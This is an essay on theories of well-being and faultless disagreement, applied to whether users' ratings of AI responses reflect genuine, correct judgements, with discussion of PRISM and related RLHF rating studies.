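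The definition also needs a restriction. Rosati (1995), who calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, notes that a fully informed person might want herself to want things that are not part of her own good. For instance, a fully informed mother might still want to sacrifice her own good for her child's. Philosophers have found it hard to say which of a person's informed wants concern her welfare.

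### Why correct people's desires?

If a person's desires determine what is good for her, it isn't obvious why anyone should use improved desires instead of the ones she has. David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out at length, thinks subjectivists have no good reason to. We replace the battery in a watch because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch's reading *made* that time correct, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, correcting Lonnie's desires makes sense if they are a guide to what is good for him, but then something other than his desires must make it good. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealise desires only because actual desires give implausible results, and he thinks a theory needs a better motivation.

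Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, but it concerns what an option would be like, not its value. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order, so that the taster responds to the ice cream and not to toothpaste used an hour ago. The researchers can do this without knowing which flavour will win. Similarly, Sobel argues, a desire that depends on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, and marrying her sweetheart would not give her that.

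Sobel adds that people who wanted to rig the theory would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to know. His reply succeeds when the person has misunderstood an option. But it justifies only as much idealisation as an accurate understanding requires, which doesn't include making the adviser calmer, kinder or more consistent than the person she advises. It also assumes that the adviser could understand all the options.

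### Can one adviser compare every life?

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no adviser could do so. He reasoned that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. To compare all of someone's possible first kisses, an adviser would have to experience each of them as a first kiss, which is impossible after the first. An adviser who already knows how to debug has the same trouble finding out how Ana would feel when she tracks down her first fault.

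Perhaps the adviser could live one life, forget it, live the next one, and remember them all at the end. Sobel treats this amnesia model as the most plausible, but objects to it too. The adviser would have memories from people with very different outlooks, and it is unclear which outlook she would use to compare the lives. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel also argued that the limitations we remove from the adviser play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things.

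Rosati doubts that such an adviser would have any authority over us. To appreciate so many lives from the inside, the adviser would have to change so much that Ana might see no reason to care what she wanted. Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her present motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Ana might want to be the kind of person who works through hard problems, although most of her motives are against doing so. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such an ideal is itself one of the person's motives, so the adviser can take it into account. That seems right, but the adviser must still decide how much weight to give the ideal, and more information may not help her.

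One reply to Sobel is that the adviser could use an accurate model of how Ana would react to each life without living through any of them, as a cook can predict that a guest will like a dish. Ana's reactions would then determine what is good for her, and the adviser's own preferences would not matter. This theory would be closer to Sumner's than to Railton's.

A better response is to drop the demand for full information. Sobel notes that some influential subjectivists never demanded it. Bernard Williams required only freedom from false beliefs, such as the belief that a glass of petrol is gin, and David Lewis required only an accurate imagination. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories that use actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed version. A good adviser could help Ana choose between two responses without comparing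 every life she could lead. The adviser would need to know roughly what the evening would be like with each response and what she would be able to do a week later.

The problem with this partial idealisation is that a few extra facts can reverse the advice. If Ana learned that next week's exam covered debugging, she might prefer B. If she then learned that her college was about to postpone the exam, she might go back to A. Each fact improves her understanding, but the next one could change her preference again. So a partial idealisation can show that she made a particular mistake without settling what is best for her.

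### Choosing how to present the facts

Even a short list of facts raises a problem, because someone has to decide how to present them. Richard Brandt defined a person's good as what she would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available relevant information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that there are many ways to present the same facts, and that they can have different effects on what a person wants. For example, an adviser could tell Ana that nine out of ten students who start from a hint find the fault, or that one in ten gives up. Both statements accurately describe the same result, but one may make her want to try B and the other may not, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

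The adviser could tell Ana both. That helps with pairs of numbers, but a fact can also come in a story, a picture or a table, and she has to take these in some order. A more promising reply is to count only the preferences that stay the same however she hears the facts. If she would choose B after any fair presentation, the choice of presentation doesn't matter. If her preference changes with the presentation, on this view there may be no answer to which response she would prefer when informed.

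Loeb (1995) argues that Brandt's theory fails to account for the common intuition that a person's informed desires are an improvement on her uninformed ones. Railton's theory does better, Loeb argues, but only by idealising so heavily that it weakens the connection between a person's good and her motivation, which Railton wanted to preserve. Loeb rejects all such theories because they depend only on what information would *cause* someone to want. For instance, an accurate and vivid picture of an operation might put a patient off having it, even though he needs it and the picture gives him no better reason to refuse.

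Someone could reply that the patient should also picture, just as vividly, what will happen without the operation. This might restore his desire for it, but might not if he is squeamish. If we then discount his squeamishness, we are judging his reaction by a standard other than information. Loeb's argument is therefore strongest against theories that treat any change the facts make to a desire as an improvement. It is weaker against Sobel's more limited claim that a desire should respond to what the option is really like, although Sobel would still need to say which responses qualify.

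### When idealisations diverge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealised theories but thinks their defenders expect too much of them. He writes about everything that is valuable relative to a person, which is broader than her welfare, but his argument applies to her welfare too. He suspects that some of the appeal of these theories comes from confusing them with the ordinary correction of mistakes about means. Their defenders usually want to go further and work out which of a person's conflicting wants should win.

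Carlsmith imagines that full information would turn him into a creature with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" might prefer a world of intricate light patterns to a world of happy puppies, for reasons the original Joe could never follow. He might even insist that creating the puppies would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there has to be a fact about whether galaxy Joe has understood something important or has merely become a stranger.

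More ordinary cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it must decide whether his ideal adviser has read it. If he read the novel, he would afterwards be glad that he had, but now he would rather not read it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the correct idealisation. The first is to find a procedure that is correct whatever the person's own attitudes. But the facts don't seem to settle whether an adviser should be calm or passionate, or how she should weigh general principles against particular intuitions. The second is to use the procedure that the person now favours. But she may be undecided, and if she isn't, she can't be wrong about the procedure. The third is to use whatever procedure she would favour once idealised. This is circular, because we would already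 need the correct procedure to work out which one she would favour. Brainwashing could also pass this test if its victims came to approve of it.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, similarly argue that the usual conditions, such as full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to think, are themselves preferences about which of our preferences should count. Someone who feels that her true preferences emerge at more emotional moments might reject these conditions. Franklin and colleagues also argue that AI systems that recommend songs or videos can change what their users want. If so, a company can't prove that it has served people well just by showing that they now like what it gives them.

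One can hope that all reasonable idealisations would eventually agree, but nobody has shown that they would. Carlsmith also suggests accepting some disagreement. He thinks that hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. Similarly, a vague word like "bald" is useful because some people are definitely bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person must lose to count as bald.

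We could turn this into a rule by saying that "B is better for Ana than A" is true if she would favour B on every acceptable idealisation, false if she would favour it on none, and otherwise neither definitely true nor definitely false. We would still need to judge which idealisations are acceptable, and people will disagree about borderline cases. Such disagreement makes no difference for Lonnie, who would favour clear liquids on any sensible idealisation. It could matter a great deal if Ana were choosing between becoming a programmer and becoming a musician, and would endorse either life once she was living it. Carlsmith thinks that in cases like this a person has to make a choice that helps to create her values. There may be nothing about her deepest concerns for an adviser to discover.

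### Goods that leave a person cold

On an *objective list* theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, so the theory doesn't need an ideal adviser. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. This leaves more room for error than the other theories do, because a person can be wrong about her ends as well as her means. If skill is on the list, Ana misses something good for her when she gives up on debugging, even if no amount of information would make her want to learn it.

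Sumner argued that no objective standard can explain what makes a life good for the person living it. In his view, the explanation is circular if the standard is that the life must be truly good for that person, and a life could meet a standard of moral goodness or excellence without being good for them. Badhwar, in *Happiness*, argues that these arguments fail and that nothing in the concept of well-being rules out an objective standard. List theorists must still explain why the things on their lists, and no others, benefit the people who have them.

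The most persistent objection is that a person might have the items on the list and feel nothing for them. Sobel reports that Railton wanted an account of a person's good that was not "intolerably alienating". Suppose that Ben has knowledge and achievements that mean nothing to him, however well he understands them. They lack the *resonance* that Railton requires, and it sounds odd to insist that they make his life go well *for him*.

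List theorists can answer much of this objection by saying that a good must engage a person when she has it, but that she may still have been wrong not to want it beforehand. A man can benefit from pineapple without wanting it in advance. Sobel, who is not a list theorist, points out that parents tell their children to try something because they might like it, and that visitors ask local people about restaurants without finding the advice alien. Some of the goods on the usual lists also involve a response already, since friends must feel something for each other.

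This is the best reply, but list theorists who give it concede something to subjectivists. It implies that knowledge would not be good for Ben if he could not care about it under any conditions, so the list would depend partly on what he is like. Sarch (2010) rejects the view that something can be good for a person for its own sake only if she is capable of caring about it, and he argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for that view succeeds. List theorists who agree with him can consistently say that Ben's knowledge is good for him anyway, but they still have to explain what he gains from knowledge that could never matter to him.

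### Mistakes about causes, consequences and reactions

Ana can be wrong about the two responses without being wrong about what matters. She may think the program fails because of a typing error, which A will fix for good, when the cause is a misunderstanding that she will carry into her next program. She may expect to remember the repair next week and find that she can't. Or she may expect to hate working from a hint and find after ten minutes that she enjoys it.

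Most of these theories can treat all three as mistakes about Ana's good, though for different reasons. On Hubin's view, she has chosen poor means to her ends. Fritzson's proviso excludes her preference for A if she favours it for a feature it lacks. Sumner can discount satisfaction that depends on misinformation, and Railton's adviser would know the facts she missed. List theorists can say she has lost a chance to gain a skill. Only a theory that counts every want, however ill-informed, has trouble explaining what went wrong.

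Suppose Ana understands the fault, knows what she will forget, correctly predicts how she would feel, and still prefers a free evening. Hubin would see no mistake if she wants the evening for its own sake, and Railton would see none if her ideal adviser agreed. A list theorist who ranks skill above rest could still say that she had chosen badly. Her tutor can correct her about causes, consequences and her own future reactions without settling that dispute. He needs a further argument to tell her that she should care more about debugging.

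## If two users disagree about a response, must one of them be mistaken?

The next morning, Ben and Ana disagree about which response is better. Ben, who met his deadline with the corrected code, says A. Ana, who is no longer tired and has used the hint to find the fault, says B. Both have read both responses carefully, and neither seems to be wrong.

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines the kind of case this seems to be, in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He then sets out a short argument that no such case can exist. If A is the better answer, then Ana, who denies this, believes something untrue. If it isn't, Ben does. Either way, one of them is mistaken. Besides ordinary logic, the argument's only premises are that "A is better" is true if and only if A is better, and that it is a mistake to believe what is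 not true. The argument applies to the taste of sardines as much as to the number of chairs in a room.

*Alethic pluralism deflationism and faultless disagreement* (Wright, 2021) distinguishes between a fault in how someone reached an opinion and the fault of holding a false one. People can reason badly and still reach a true opinion, or reason well and reach a false one. Splitting a restaurant bill is an exception, because anyone who follows the method correctly gets the right answer. Wright calls a disagreement faultless only if neither person is at fault in either way.

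Whether Ben and Ana are in that position depends on what they mean by "better", which can be understood in at least five ways.

### One fact for everyone

If "A is the better answer" states a fact that is the same for everyone, then Ben and Ana contradict each other and one of them is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel calls people who hold this view about taste unmitigated realists. He objects that they can't explain why we treat disagreements about different subjects so differently. When two people disagree about how many others are in the room, they assume that somebody has miscounted and they count again, but when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they usually don't try to settle it.

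A more moderate realist can say that one of the two has a false belief but that both reached their beliefs by faultless methods. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it is unclear how Ben could have all the relevant evidence, make no error in using it, and still reach a false belief. Kölbel also considers Wright's 2001 proposal, which relies on intuitionistic logic. In that logic, "it is not the case that neither is mistaken" does not imply "one of them is mistaken", so a realist can accept the first claim without asserting the second. But he can't deny the second either, so he can't contradict someone who insists that either Ben or Ana must be wrong.

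The absolute reading has a simpler problem in this case. Ben would agree that B taught Ana more, and Ana would agree that A let Ben meet his deadline. After that, neither needs to think there is anything left to discover. A follower of Moore could say they still don't know which response did more good in total. That is a real question, but they don't seem to have been arguing about it.

### An unspoken "for me"

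According to *contextualism*, what a speaker states with a sentence like "A is better" depends on the context. If Ben and Ana each leave a "for me" unspoken, Ben has said that A is better for him, and Ana has said that B is better for her. These claims don't contradict each other, so both may be right.

In some disagreements, neither person is mistaken. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, describes two people facing each other across a dinner table. One judges that the salt is to the right of the pepper, and the other judges the opposite. Dasgupta calls a judgement subjective when its accuracy depends on a point of view, which here is just a place at the table.

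By this test, "A is the better answer", with its unspoken "for me", is subjective because it is accurate from Ben's position but not from Ana's. "B is better for Ana" is not subjective, because although its truth depends partly on facts about Ana, those facts are the same whether the judge is Ben, the tutor or Ana herself. Similarly, everyone at the table can agree on where the salt is from Ana's point of view.

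Contextualists have trouble explaining Ana's "No". If Ben means "A is better for Ben", her reply would be as strange as saying "No, I'm not" when Ben says he is hungry. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement.

Kölbel adds an argument about changes of mind. Suppose that on Monday someone believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and that he himself prefers Matisse. After looking at some paintings on Tuesday, he no longer thinks Matisse is better. He will now want to say that his belief about which painter is better was false, but that his belief about his own preference was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He couldn't say this if "Matisse is better" just meant "I prefer Matisse".

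"Better for me" does not mean "I prefer", so Ana can still say that she preferred A last night but was wrong to think it better for her. But Ben could sensibly say, "B was the better answer, though A was better for me that morning." A contextualist must then find another meaning for "better answer", such as better for most people who are learning to program. Contexts can be flexible enough to allow that, and Zakkou's book *Faultless Disagreement* defends contextualism about personal taste at length. Contextualism describes Ben and Ana well if they stop arguing once they spell out "for me", and badly if they carry on.

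### Is being better like being in motion?

Some philosophers make value relative without claiming that speakers leave anything unspoken. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Gilbert Harman holds that no act is right or wrong absolutely, just as nothing moves absolutely. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. Similarly, an act is wrong only relative to a moral framework, which Harman defines as a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow. He means this primarily as a claim about the world, not about language. He thinks people who believed in absolute motion still made true judgements, because they were unknowingly responding to motion relative to some salient background.

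In Harman's example, Jack, who has a vegetarian framework, says that eating meat is wrong, and Jill, who doesn't, says that it isn't. Harman counts both judgements as true. That seems to commit him to a contradiction, since "eating meat is wrong" is supposedly true if and only if eating meat is wrong. He replies that this principle does not apply to relative claims. For example, if Jill looks down from Saturn and says that Harman is moving, he can count her remark as true even though he is sitting still at his desk.

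In *What is Relativism?*, Boghossian doubts that we should reinterpret other people's judgements in this way to make them true. Harman thinks it would be "mean-spirited" to say that our ancestors were always wrong about motion. But our ancestors also said that the soul leaves the body at death, and Boghossian thinks it would be absurd to make that true by taking it to be about loss of consciousness. He prefers to say that they made an understandable error about motion, and that Galileo gave us relational claims to replace theirs.

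His main objection is that the same replacement fails for morality. "The Earth moves relative to the Sun" does not contain the old claim that the Earth simply moves, because it relates two things by a new concept. Moral relativists, however, usually replace "stealing is wrong" with "according to moral code M, stealing is wrong", which still contains the old claim. The code consists of general claims of the same kind, so if there are no absolute moral facts, those claims are false too. It is hard to see how anyone could keep accepting a code while believing that everything in it is false. Calling the claims incomplete rather than false doesn't help, because only a code could complete them, and the code would also consist of incomplete claims.

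The replacement also fails to guide anyone's actions. A thief can agree that stealing is wrong according to moral code M, since this only reports what follows from M. Boghossian adds in *Three Kinds of Relativism* that the disagreement disappears again, because someone who condemns slavery according to one code does not contradict someone who permits it according to another. These arguments assume that a moral code is a set of claims. Boghossian deals separately with the suggestion that it is a set of commands.

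The same objections apply to "A is better according to Ben's standard" but not to "B is better for Ana". Harman treats "good for" as an example of relativity in value. Rosati answers that if he means what is good for a person's welfare, he has confused relativism with a claim about a relation. She takes "good for" to be a single relation, so it works like "moves relative to the track" and contains no claim that the thing is good, period. So if B is better for Ana, this is simply true, and anyone who denies it is mistaken, whatever their moral code.

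### Truth that depends on the judge

Kölbel wants to keep both the disagreement and the absence of fault, so he changes the rule about mistakes. On his rule, a belief is mistaken if it is untrue from the believer's *own* perspective, where a perspective assigns truth or falsity to propositions. This is relativism about truth. Ben and Ana then disagree about the same proposition, and each can be right to believe what they do.

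Boghossian reports a suggestion by David Lewis and others that someone who says "It is raining" in New York and someone who says it in Chicago express the same complete thought, which can be true relative to one city and false relative to the other. On Kölbel's view, perspectives play a role similar to that of the cities, and two people in the same room can have different perspectives.

A person can have false beliefs even about matters that depend on her perspective. Kölbel suggests that people learn rules for using a concept, and that the rules for "tasty" connect it with the believer's own reactions. So someone who finds anchovies disgusting would be mistaken to believe they are tasty. The rules for counting chairs, by contrast, require everyone to agree on the number. If "better answer" works like "tasty", Ben can still be wrong about A, for example because he has confused it with another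 response.

In John MacFarlane's version, as Dasgupta describes it, the truth of a judgement depends on who is *assessing* it, and not (or not only) on who made it. Ben's remark is true when he assesses it but false when Ana does, which explains why she says "No".

Boghossian thinks that relativism about truth faces a very difficult dilemma. The trouble might start because Ben's belief is false by Ana's standards, which seems to give her as much reason as any realist to call him mistaken. She can add that the belief is true by his standards, but if that excuses him completely, it is unclear what she was rejecting when she said "No".

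When two people add up a bill and get different totals, each has a reason to check. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement, by contrast, never rationally requires either side to revise a belief, so the kind of disagreement relativists have preserved lacks the usual importance. Kölbel accepts part of this. He agrees with Huw Price that people who treated every disagreement as faultless would have little incentive to exchange reasons, so he would allow faultless disagreement only on some subjects. Allowing it seems sensible for sardines but riskier for AI responses, because Ben may have overlooked something about B that he would want to know.

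### Expressing an attitude

*Expressivists* hold that calling A the better answer expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing it. In A. J. Ayer's version, the attitude is neither true nor false and has no logical relation to anyone else's. Ben and Ana therefore don't contradict each other, and neither is mistaken about value. If they seem to be disputing a question of value, Ayer would say they are really disputing a related fact, such as whether the code runs. Ayer's view makes it hard to explain how people reason about value, or why they go on disagreeing when they accept all the same facts.

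Simon Blackburn's version allows logical relations between evaluative judgements, so Ben and Ana can properly disagree. Kölbel replies that his original argument can then be restated without the word "true". If A is better, Ana is mistaken to judge that it isn't, and if A is not better, Ben is mistaken to judge that it is.

Dasgupta describes a conflict that depends less on logic. Suppose that judging charity to be good amounts to having a plan for anybody in certain situations to promote charity. If one person has this plan and another does not, their plans may be incompatible. They can't resolve the conflict by agreeing that each is right from their own point of view, because the conflict is the difference between those points of view.

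Whether Ben and Ana conflict in this way depends on whom their plans cover. Ana can share the plan "Give finished code to anyone with a deadline in ten minutes", but she will reject "Give finished code to everyone who pastes in a broken function", and she can do so without thinking that Ben has any facts wrong. Expressivists can still count a judgement as mistaken if it doesn't match the judge's own attitudes. Ben might say that A is better because his colleagues say so, when he would rather have the hint. Expressivists have more difficulty explaining what Ben would have been wrong about if Ana talked him out of his plan.

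### Proposing a standard

Ben and Ana may instead be trying to decide what to count as a better answer. Kölbel observes in a footnote that people are sometimes unsure of the rules for a concept, and may be "just negotiating what they are to be".

Dasgupta discusses the offside rule in football, which shows how this differs from a dispute about facts. Roughly, an attacker is now offside if she is closer to the opponents' goal than the second-last opponent when a teammate passes the ball. Under the rules of 1866, it was the third-last opponent. Whether an attacker is offside under either rule depends only on where the players are. But nothing independent of human beings makes either rule the right one, and people keep the current one because they enjoy the game it produces. Dasgupta concludes that the truth of a judgement can be objective even when the choice of concept is subjective.

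"Better" could mean "gives the user working code soonest" or "leaves the user able to repair a similar fault next week". Response A is better by the first standard, and response B by the second. If Ben is proposing the first standard and Ana the second, they have not contradicted each other about the responses, and neither is mistaken about them. But a proposal can still be a bad one. If they were choosing a rule for rating answers in a debugging course, Ben's would defeat the purpose of the course, and he could come to see this.

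This interpretation is implausible for many ordinary exchanges. Most people who say B is better think they are describing B, and two strangers who will never rate anything together don't need a common rule. In Boghossian's example, Dora and Norma disagree about whether health care coverage ought to be universal. They know they have different moral standards, and they are not disputing what the words mean.

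### Hume's qualified critics

None of these interpretations determines whose liking deserves more weight. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, tried to answer that question without supposing that beauty is a quality in things. He begins with the view that every sentiment is right because it refers to nothing beyond itself, but points out that nobody holds this view consistently. People would find ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. We treat tastes as equal only when the things compared are nearly equal.

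Hume's explanation is that some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please people whose faculties are in good order. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them, until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

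Hume says a qualified critic has good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He defines the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of such critics. He grants that it may be hard to say who they are, but he thinks this is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. His standard therefore consists of what certain people like, and factual tests determine whose likings count.

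The key shows that the kinsmen could detect leather and iron, but not that these tastes made the wine worse. Someone who enjoyed a hint of iron could accept the key as evidence and still reject the verdict. Hume therefore also needs the claim that human beings are alike enough for qualified critics to converge. His evidence is that some works, such as Homer's, have pleased people for two thousand years in very different countries.

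Someone who met Hume's conditions would be a useful judge of A and B. She would have run the code, noticed whether the hint skipped a step, and seen many other answers to similar questions. Hume says we need a calm mind and a suitable occasion to judge well, so Ana's opinion this morning has more authority than the mark she gave when she was tired. He also says a critic must take the position of the audience a speech was meant for, and judge a work by how well it serves its purpose. So a good critic would not mark B down for being useless to Ben if it was meant for Ana.

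Hume expects even good critics to differ somewhat, because people vary in temperament and come from different periods and countries. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Readers also differ in whether they like concise or ornate writing. Hume calls these preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them. Two equally skilled programmers might likewise disagree about whether a terse explanation is better than a longer, slower one.

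Hume is less tolerant about morals. If a poet describes vicious conduct without condemning it, Hume considers this a real defect in the poem, whatever people thought when it was written, partly because he cannot bring himself to share the poet's sentiments. But one of Homer's contemporaries could have said the same about Hume's sentiments, so this exception needs a further argument, and his theory of taste does not include one.

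### Sorting disagreements about responses

When two users give opposite ratings, the ratings alone don't show why they differ. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a study of how people identify the human values behind arguments, warns that merging several people's labels into a single "ground truth" can hide meaningful disagreement. In the study, models trained to detect subjectivity directly were best at flagging arguments that people may reasonably read in different ways. Someone still has to find out what a flagged disagreement is about. For AI responses, it helps to start with explanations that would mean the users don't actually disagree.

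Ben and Ana may have *different beneficiaries* in mind. We can check by adding their names to the judgements. If Ben accepts that B is better for Ana, and Ana accepts that A is better for Ben, their judgements don't conflict and neither was mistaken.

They may also differ over the *meaning of "helpful"*, as people who rate AI responses sometimes do. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance in writing, but that critics mean different things by it when they discuss particular works. The users can resolve this kind of disagreement by replacing the word with a description. Suppose Ben says that A gives working code sooner, and Ana says that B teaches more. If each accepts what the other has said, they disagreed only about a word. Neither was wrong about the responses, although if the instructions defined "helpful", one of them may have misread the definition.

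If they still disagree, it may be about a *plain fact*, such as whether A's code also works on an empty list or whether B's hint points to the right line. Then one of them is mistaken, though perhaps not because they formed their opinion badly, and they can run the code to find out who is right.

When two people disagree about *what the user needs*, both are making claims about the same person, so specifying whom the response is better for does not remove the disagreement. Ben may think that A was better for Ana because she had to hand in a working program, while her tutor thinks that B was better because she needed the practice. At least one of them is normally mistaken, and Ana's own rating does not settle which. The exception is when acceptable idealisations of Ana would favour different responses. Neither claim is then definitely true, and nobody is justified in being certain of either.

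Finally, two people may agree about all of this and still differ in their *ultimate priorities*. Suppose Ben and the tutor agree on how much Ana would learn from each response, how much of her evening each would take, and what she wants. The tutor still ranks skill above rest, while Ben does the opposite. A realist will say that at least one of them is wrong. A relativist about truth will say that both may be right by their own standards, and an expressivist may describe the disagreement as a conflict between their plans.

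Their disagreement does not show that either is mistaken, and examining the responses more closely won't settle it. They can still argue usefully. The tutor may value skill so highly only because he falsely believes that everyone who learns to debug finds a job. Or Ben may give up his ranking when he sees what it would imply for his own trainee. If both men keep their priorities after such arguments, there is little reason to call either mistaken unless the realist can say what that man has missed.

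## Do users' ratings show what helped them?

Ben and the tutor could argue about Ana's evening because they knew a lot about it. A company that trains an assistant may know only that Ana gave response A a higher mark than response B. If the company concludes that A helped her more, it assumes that the mark reflects a judgement she really holds and that this judgement is correct. Either assumption could be wrong. Ana may have chosen the number of stars without much thought, and might have chosen differently an hour later. Or she may firmly believe that A taught her as much as B would have, and then fail to find a similar fault next week.

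*Approval* is a user's favourable rating of a response, and *benefit* is the good the response does her. Researchers can check whether approval reflects a settled judgement by asking the same person again or rewording the question. To check whether approval goes with benefit, they have to measure benefit separately.

### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence about what influences users' ratings comes from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with AI models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models in November and December 2023.

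Participants first completed a survey in which they rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that a model had qualities such as being factual, fluent, safe or creative, or reflecting their own values. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores between 86 and 89. They were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54.

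Each participant then held about six conversations on topics she chose, some of them about her values or something controversial. Up to four models answered her opening message, and she rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from her so that her earlier scores would not influence later ones. She continued the conversation with the model she had rated highest. At the end, she rated that model's first answer on the qualities from the survey, said how much each quality had mattered to her choice, and wrote comments. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted to know what the participants thought.

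The participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and they were paid to talk to the models. Few of them were likely to be in Ben's position, with a real fault to repair and ten minutes to do it. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, much shorter than most assistants' answers today.

PRISM has no independent measure of whether users benefited. If someone asked for advice about finding a job, nobody checked whether she found one. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences may conflict with their own interests, because people can be short-sighted or badly informed. The dataset can help show how settled people's judgements are, but not whether they are correct.

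### Ratings with no judgement behind them

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions months apart and found that many of them had answered almost at random.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers of AI assistants have the same problem. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an assistant on people's judgements.) They distinguish four kinds of response, and looked for them in PRISM by searching for participants who had rated the same reply, by the same model to the same message, more than once. In 44 cases the marks were at least 15 points apart.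 They classified these cases by hand:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One person's marks for the same reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly greeting in answer to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the question | 4 |
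| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be firm yet | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

The idea of a constructed preference comes from psychologists such as Paul Slovic, who argued that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. A user may find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. People also sometimes choose one option over another but rate the other higher when they judge the two separately, which is one sign that they are constructing their preferences. This matters to developers because they use both choices and ratings.

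Ghafouri and colleagues think constructed preferences still carry some information, since they show which considerations influenced the person when she answered. A genuine preference, by contrast, should stay roughly the same over time and when the question is worded differently, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what she does.

We can't infer from the table that most ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their view of what someone could plausibly have a preference about, and they reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting. But participants often rated a reply alongside several others, and the researchers did not match those other replies between ratings. Someone who rates replies by comparison could have a stable preference and still give the same plain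 greeting 50 when the others are just as plain and 10 when one of them is much warmer.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of harm, rather than helpfulness, using a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of prompts she had rated. They counted a rater as inconsistent if her scores varied nearly as much within themes as in the random sets. Removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent raters also scored prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average.

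This shows that the verdict can depend heavily on who is on the panel, but not that the excluded raters made mistakes. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose one rater gives a low danger score to a question about which household objects to keep away from a patient at risk of self-harm, and a high score to a request for methods. Another rater scores both near 100. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, so she may count as less consistent, although she judged more carefully.

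A better test used three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. In about 17 per cent of these comparisons, a rater's two marks differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A settled judgement about harm is unlikely to explain both marks.

Consistent ratings can also mislead a developer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose Ana always reads it as "informative" and Ben as "actionable". Each may give the same ratings again a month later, but averaging Ana's ratings with Ben's combines answers to different questions. Repeating the question won't reveal this. The developer would have to interview the raters, or test statistically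 whether groups that give similar answers to related questions answer this one differently.

### What people say they want and what they reward

Another way to look for a settled judgement is to compare people's stated priorities with their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* for 1,396 PRISM participants, using 29,347 answers to their opening messages. They compared answers only when the same person received them in reply to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result.

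Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. An answer longer by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, scored about 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. A similar increase in relevance to the question added about 3.7 points, and a similar increase in lists and headings added about 1.9. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by about 2.1 points.

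Participants tended to find longer answers more factual and informative, but this doesn't show that people are easily impressed by length. The answers were meant to stay within 50 words, and one of 60 words may contain something useful that one of 30 words leaves out. The researchers had no independent check of whether participants were right, and nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping its content the same.

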